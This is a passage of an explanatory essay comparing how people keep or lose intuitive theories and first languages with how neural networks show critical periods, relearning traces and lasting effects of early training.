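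The delays are not enough to support the claim in that article's title. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so many students had probably never learned the scientific view of evolution or mechanics and therefore didn't hold both it and an older theory. Some of the counterintuitive statements are also harder for other reasons. For example, judging whether 1/13 is greater than 1/30 requires comparing two different denominators, while 12/13 and 1/13 have the same denominator.

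Shtulman and Valcarcel also report a longer delay for topics that children come to understand late (507 ms) than for those they understand early (375 ms), and infer that recently replaced theories cause more conflict. But their figures for the individual topics average about 300 ms for the late topics and 376 ms for the early ones, so the inference is unreliable.

Other experiments test people under time pressure. *Tempering the tension between science and intuition* (Shtulman and Young, 2023) reviews studies in which hurried adults denied that plants are alive, and hurried physicists tended to accept that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Even biology professors were slower and less accurate at classifying plants as alive than at classifying animals. Shtulman and Young point out that such experts may have little practice with these questions. A biologist who studies reactions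 inside cells may not think about whether plants are alive any more often than anyone else.

### Physicists in a scanner

Asking physicists about physics would be a fairer test of expertise. In *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021) recorded the brain activity of 25 physicists as they judged 64 statements about physics and 64 about biology. They paired each statement that contradicted a naive idea with one about the same concept that agreed with that idea.

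| Statements | Correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Physics, agreeing with naive idea | 96.3% | 3.54 s |
| Physics, contradicting naive idea | 80.6% | 4.18 s |
| Biology, agreeing with naive idea | 89.6% | 3.18 s |
| Biology, contradicting naive idea | 76.4% | 3.46 s |

A doctorate had not removed the difference. The delay was longer in physics than in biology, but the statements in the two fields differed in length, so that comparison means little. The study also had no participants without scientific training, so it can't show how much of the difference the physicists' education had removed.

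Several frontal regions were more active when a statement contradicted a naive idea, including the left inferior frontal gyrus, which is often active when people suppress a habitual response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists were inhibiting naive ideas, but warn that they inferred this from which regions were active. Those regions are also involved in many other processes, including working memory. The physicists also spent longer on the counterintuitive statements, and longer thought of any kind could raise the activity.

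### What a delay can establish

People could be slower and less accurate without any separate act of inhibition. In a common model of quick decisions, a person accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold a in favour of one answer. If evidence for the correct answer builds up at an average rate v, and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the probability of a correct answer and the mean decision time are

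p = 1/(1 + e^(−2av))

mean time = (a/v)(2p − 1)

With a set to 1, the physicists' accuracy of 96.3% requires a v of 1.63, which gives an average time of 0.57 units. Their accuracy of 80.6% requires a v of 0.71, which gives an average of 0.86 units, about 51% longer. The times that Allaire-Duquette and colleagues measured rose by only 18%, but they include reading the statement and pressing a button. If reading and pressing took about 2.3 seconds, which is plausible for a nine-word sentence, the model would fit both the accuracy and the delay.

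The rate v is low whenever the net evidence for the correct answer is weak. A physicist who knows the science well but still has a conflicting intuition could have the same v as one who knows the science less well but has no such intuition. Speed and accuracy on one test therefore can't distinguish coexistence from incomplete learning. A language model's log-odds have the same ambiguity, since they give only the difference in support for two answers.

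Experiments that change what people know are more informative. Shtulman and Young gave 138 students a tutorial that explained the science and refuted common misconceptions. Afterwards, the students judged counterintuitive statements more accurately but no faster. In another experiment, 100 students answered more accurately, but no faster, with scientific images such as force diagrams than with everyday images such as barbells.

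If the tutorial had only strengthened the evidence for the scientific answer, v would have risen and students' answers would have become faster as well as more accurate. Shtulman and Young conclude that the conflict remained and that students became better at resolving it in favour of science. But a tutorial about misconceptions may also make students more careful. Extra care raises a, which makes answers more accurate but slower, and this could cancel the gain in speed from a higher v. Extra care should also slow answers to intuitive statements, so comparing these with answers to counterintuitive statements could separate the two explanations.

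The accuracy gap appears early in schooling. In *How Children’s Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, Young and Shtulman (2020) found that 142 children aged 5 to 12 scored 18.5 percentage points higher on intuitive statements than on counterintuitive ones. A tutorial lasting about seven minutes raised their accuracy on counterintuitive statements by 9.4 points in the subject it covered. Many of these children were still learning the science, so this gap does not prove that an old theory persists after conceptual change.

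Evidence from illness is harder to explain by incomplete learning. Young and Shtulman describe earlier research in which people with Alzheimer's disease made the same mistakes as preschoolers about what is alive, even with plenty of time, and defined life by movement. Presumably most of them had once known better. They may have kept the childhood theory all along, or formed it again from seeing that animals move about and plants mostly don't.

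### Training children to hold back an answer

If people overcome intuitions by inhibiting them, practice at inhibition should help children with counterintuitive lessons. Children who are better at holding back a habitual response tend to solve counterintuitive problems better, but general ability could also explain the correlation. Earlier training on abstract inhibition tasks usually improved performance only on those tasks. *Domain-Specific Inhibitory Control Training to Improve Children’s Learning of Counterintuitive Concepts* (Wilkinson, Smid and colleagues, 2019) therefore built the practice into mathematics and science questions from the school curriculum, in a classroom program called Stop & Think.

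Their trial, of pupils aged 7 to 10, compared 172 who used the program with 284 who had their usual lessons. Before and after the trial, the pupils answered 16 questions that invite a misconception, half of them about concepts that also appear in the program. Improvement on the other half would be stronger evidence that pupils had learned to hold back a first response, because improvement on concepts in the program could come from learning the material.

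The trial could not fully isolate the effect of inhibition, because the comparison pupils had no new activity. An equally novel program that taught the same concepts without asking pupils to stop and think would have been a closer control. Wilkinson and colleagues also assigned classes partly according to which schools had enough computers, so differences between schools could have affected the results.

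### Languages learned late and languages lost

Second languages become harder to learn after childhood, and adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language entirely. Some scientists attribute such critical-period effects to the brain's biological maturation, while others attribute them to learning itself, which might make any network more rigid. Artificial neural networks learn but don't mature biologically, so researchers have used them to test whether learning alone can produce these effects.

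In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of small transformer from scratch. They trained some models on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish for six passes, then on the same amount of English. Other models alternated between the two languages from the beginning. The models that started English late did as well as those that alternated, or slightly better, whereas people who start a second language late do worse than those who learn both from the beginning. The result for the models was similar when training on each language lasted for 48 passes instead of six.

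The models also differed from people in how they forgot. When English came first and then stopped, they lost almost everything they had learned about it, but they kept it if English continued alongside the new language. To imitate a maturing brain, Constantinescu and colleagues added a penalty for changing the weights that had mattered most for the first language:

loss = loss on the second language + λ × penalty

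A large λ preserved the first language and almost prevented the model from learning the second. A single reduction in plasticity can therefore produce both patterns seen in humans, though they may have a different cause in people.

Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge that they raised the learning rate again when the second language began, which may have restored some of the models' plasticity. They also measured what the models could still do in the first language, but not how fast the models could relearn it.

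*Lost but not erased*, the August 2026 study of relearning in speech models, did measure this. The researchers modelled their experiment on international adoptees, who may lose all conscious knowledge of their birth language but later relearn its sounds unusually quickly. The models had 109 million parameters and trained on the first language for up to 8,400 updates before switching abruptly to the second. The researchers kept the learning rate constant after its initial rise, so a falling rate couldn't have frozen the early weights in place.

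The researchers trained one model on German and then French. After 4,000 updates on French, they connected its encoder, which processes sound, to the decoder from a German model. The combination predicted 25.9% of German tokens correctly, about the same as with shuffled sound (25.4%). As with a probe carried over from another model, this failure alone doesn't show that the information was lost.

When training returned to German, the model reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than a model that had learned only French, and in 12.8% fewer than one that had learned English and then French. If the French-only model needed 1,000 steps, this model would need 857 and the English-then-French model about 983. Most of the saving therefore came from the earlier German rather than from learning an additional language, but relearning German still took most of the steps that the French-only model needed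 to learn it.

The traces were strongest in the lowest layers, which process sounds before the network identifies speech sounds such as vowels. Swapping these layers with those of a French-only model reduced the relearning advantage more than swapping higher ones. More early experience didn't always leave a stronger trace: on average, the trace peaked after 5,000 to 6,700 updates and then began to decline, whereas people's first languages become harder to lose as they grow up.

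Traces of German survived in the model but did not hinder it from learning French. It reached 80% accuracy on French with 30% fewer updates than a model trained only on French, and its final accuracy was practically the same (93.6% against 93.7%).

### Blurred images and lasting damage

In vision networks, by contrast, poor early training data can limit later learning. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained networks to recognise objects in small images, blurred to imitate a childhood cataract. They then switched to clear images for another 160 passes through the data. If the blur lasted beyond about the first 40 to 60 passes, the final error was as much as three times that of a network trained only on clear images. A short period of blur did the most harm around the 30th pass and little or none late in training. The effect also appeared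 with a constant learning rate.

Other kinds of early training did less damage. Turning the images upside down or scrambling the labels had almost no lasting effect, although the network trained on scrambled labels then had to replace every answer it had learned. Pure noise did harm, but less than blur. A network can learn to recognise objects in blurred images without fine detail, and Achille and colleagues suggest that learning this way made it harder to use the detail later.

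The noise comparison is roughly a matched control, because both networks lost the same amount of time on clear images. What the network learned from the blur apparently did harm beyond that lost time. But blur also removes information, so the result is better evidence about representations that fail to develop than about false beliefs that resist correction.

This difference may reconcile the studies. German and English share much useful structure, so a model that learns German first can reuse many of its representations for English. A network trained only on blurred images gains little from developing detectors for fine texture. If this explanation is right, early training is most likely to do lasting harm when it leads a network to build later processing on inadequate low-level features, and wrong answers are much easier to change. Nobody has tested this by varying both the features and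 the answers in one language model.

### Where people and models differ

As a child learns, the child's brain removes many unused connections and insulates others, on a partly biological schedule. A transformer normally keeps the same layers and number of weights throughout training, and its developers choose how quickly the learning rate falls. Loss of plasticity in a model trained for a very long time could therefore resemble a critical period without having the same cause.

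People also appear to have partly separate memory systems. The hippocampus can store a new experience quickly, while the cortex changes more slowly, so a surprising fact need not immediately disrupt older knowledge. A language model can hold a new fact temporarily in its prompt, but fine-tuning stores the fact in the same weights as older knowledge. So if a model forgets unrelated facts after fine-tuning, that is only weak evidence that a student would forget them after a physics lesson.

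The brain reactivates old memories during rest and sleep, and everyday life keeps supplying evidence for intuitive theories. The sun still appears to cross the sky, and a pushed box still stops. A childhood theory that seems to survive in a physicist may therefore persist partly because the physicist keeps relearning it. A model usually gets much less of this repetition during tuning, unless developers mix in pretraining text. Tuning data still contains ordinary language, so it will reinforce grammar and common phrases more than a particular false belief.

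Inhibition is especially hard to compare between people and models. A physicist can notice a tempting answer, hold it back and take another half second. A standard transformer processes each new token in one pass through a fixed series of layers. Some components may oppose others during that pass, but the model can't extend it when a question is difficult. Ren and Wang compare changes in log-probability with human response times in their repetition test, but a change in log-probability doesn't measure time.

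Written reasoning is a closer counterpart to deliberation, because it lets a model compute more before answering. The preview version of o1 used more reasoning tokens on unfamiliar ciphers, much as people take longer over counterintuitive statements. But more reasoning didn't consistently help the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on false claims. A fair comparison would match hurried people with models that answer at once, and unhurried people with models that can reason at length.

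Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times the number of words a child would hear by the age of 18 at 20,000 words a day (about 130 million). But the child also sees, touches and moves things, which text can only describe. A model may need many examples to learn what a child learns by dropping a spoon, but it may also have read thousands of correct explanations of an idea that most people meet once in a classroom.

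Children and models also meet those explanations in a different order. A child spends years with an intuitive theory before a teacher introduces the scientific one. In pretraining, a model usually reads stories, textbooks and corrections of common misconceptions mixed together, so it may never go through a period with only the intuitive theory. The model that used a false gravity law but could also reject it seems to resemble the physicists with two theories, except that it had learned the correct law first.

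### Pretraining as evolution or childhood

Pretraining resembles evolution in that both are slow, use many resources, and come before the learning we usually observe. Evolution gave people dispositions that schooling has to work with, and pretraining gives a model representations that tuning can use. The comparison also explains why a disposition might survive in a setting where it no longer helps.

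The way developers have chosen architectures and training methods over many years is a better counterpart to evolution than one pretraining run. Evolution passes on a genome, not what individuals have learned, and much of what the genome transmits is a way of building a brain that can learn. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which could hold at most 750 megabytes at two bits each. An eight-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, and instruction tuning starts with all of it, including the facts and mistakes learned in pretraining.

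Childhood is a better comparison for pretraining in that a child also learns particular facts and habits. But instruction tuning is not much like school. School teaches years of new material, much of it formal, while instruction tuning is comparatively short and often teaches a model how to respond. A model sees most of its textbooks during pretraining, which is probably also when it learns most of the physics it knows.

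These comparisons can still suggest useful hypotheses. Research on people suggested the relearning test, which detected traces that the speech models' performance had not revealed. The work with matched statements suggests another test. Researchers could measure how strongly a base model prefers the correct answer for intuitive and counterintuitive statements, tune it on science lessons, and measure again. If accuracy rose but the gap between the two kinds of statement remained, tuning would have taught the model to answer correctly without removing the effect of the intuition. Researchers would need to match the statements for difficulty and familiarity, as they do in studies of people.

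The comparison between people and language models is only limited evidence. Constantinescu and colleagues argue that if we knew nothing else about the two, we should treat both as ordinary examples of learners and expect them to share properties. But we know of many differences, any of which could affect whether an old pattern survives. It is also easy to choose a convenient example, since learning English late did not harm a language model, but seeing clear images late did harm a vision network.

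A network can provide firmer evidence against a claim about all learners. The claim that successful learning always produces a critical period, for example, is refuted by one successful learner without one. Constantinescu and colleagues offer their models as such a case, although the GPT-2 models chose the grammatical sentence in only about 75% of pairs, compared with 89% agreement among people. The speech models in *Lost but not erased* show that a lasting trace doesn't require a maturing brain. The paper therefore argues that anyone proposing a biological explanation should show what maturation adds to the effects of experience. Neither result establishes what happens in a child, just as a physicist's hesitation over a statement about gravity can't establish what instruction tuning left inside a language model.

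Researchers could remove the difference in order by pretraining a small model on everyday descriptions of motion and then on physics texts. They could compare it with a second model pretrained on the same texts mixed together. If only the first continued to favour everyday answers after identical tuning, learning everyday ideas before physics, as children do, would matter for models too. Training a third model on the physics texts first would show whether the everyday ideas lasted because they came early or whether the most recent material had the greatest effect.
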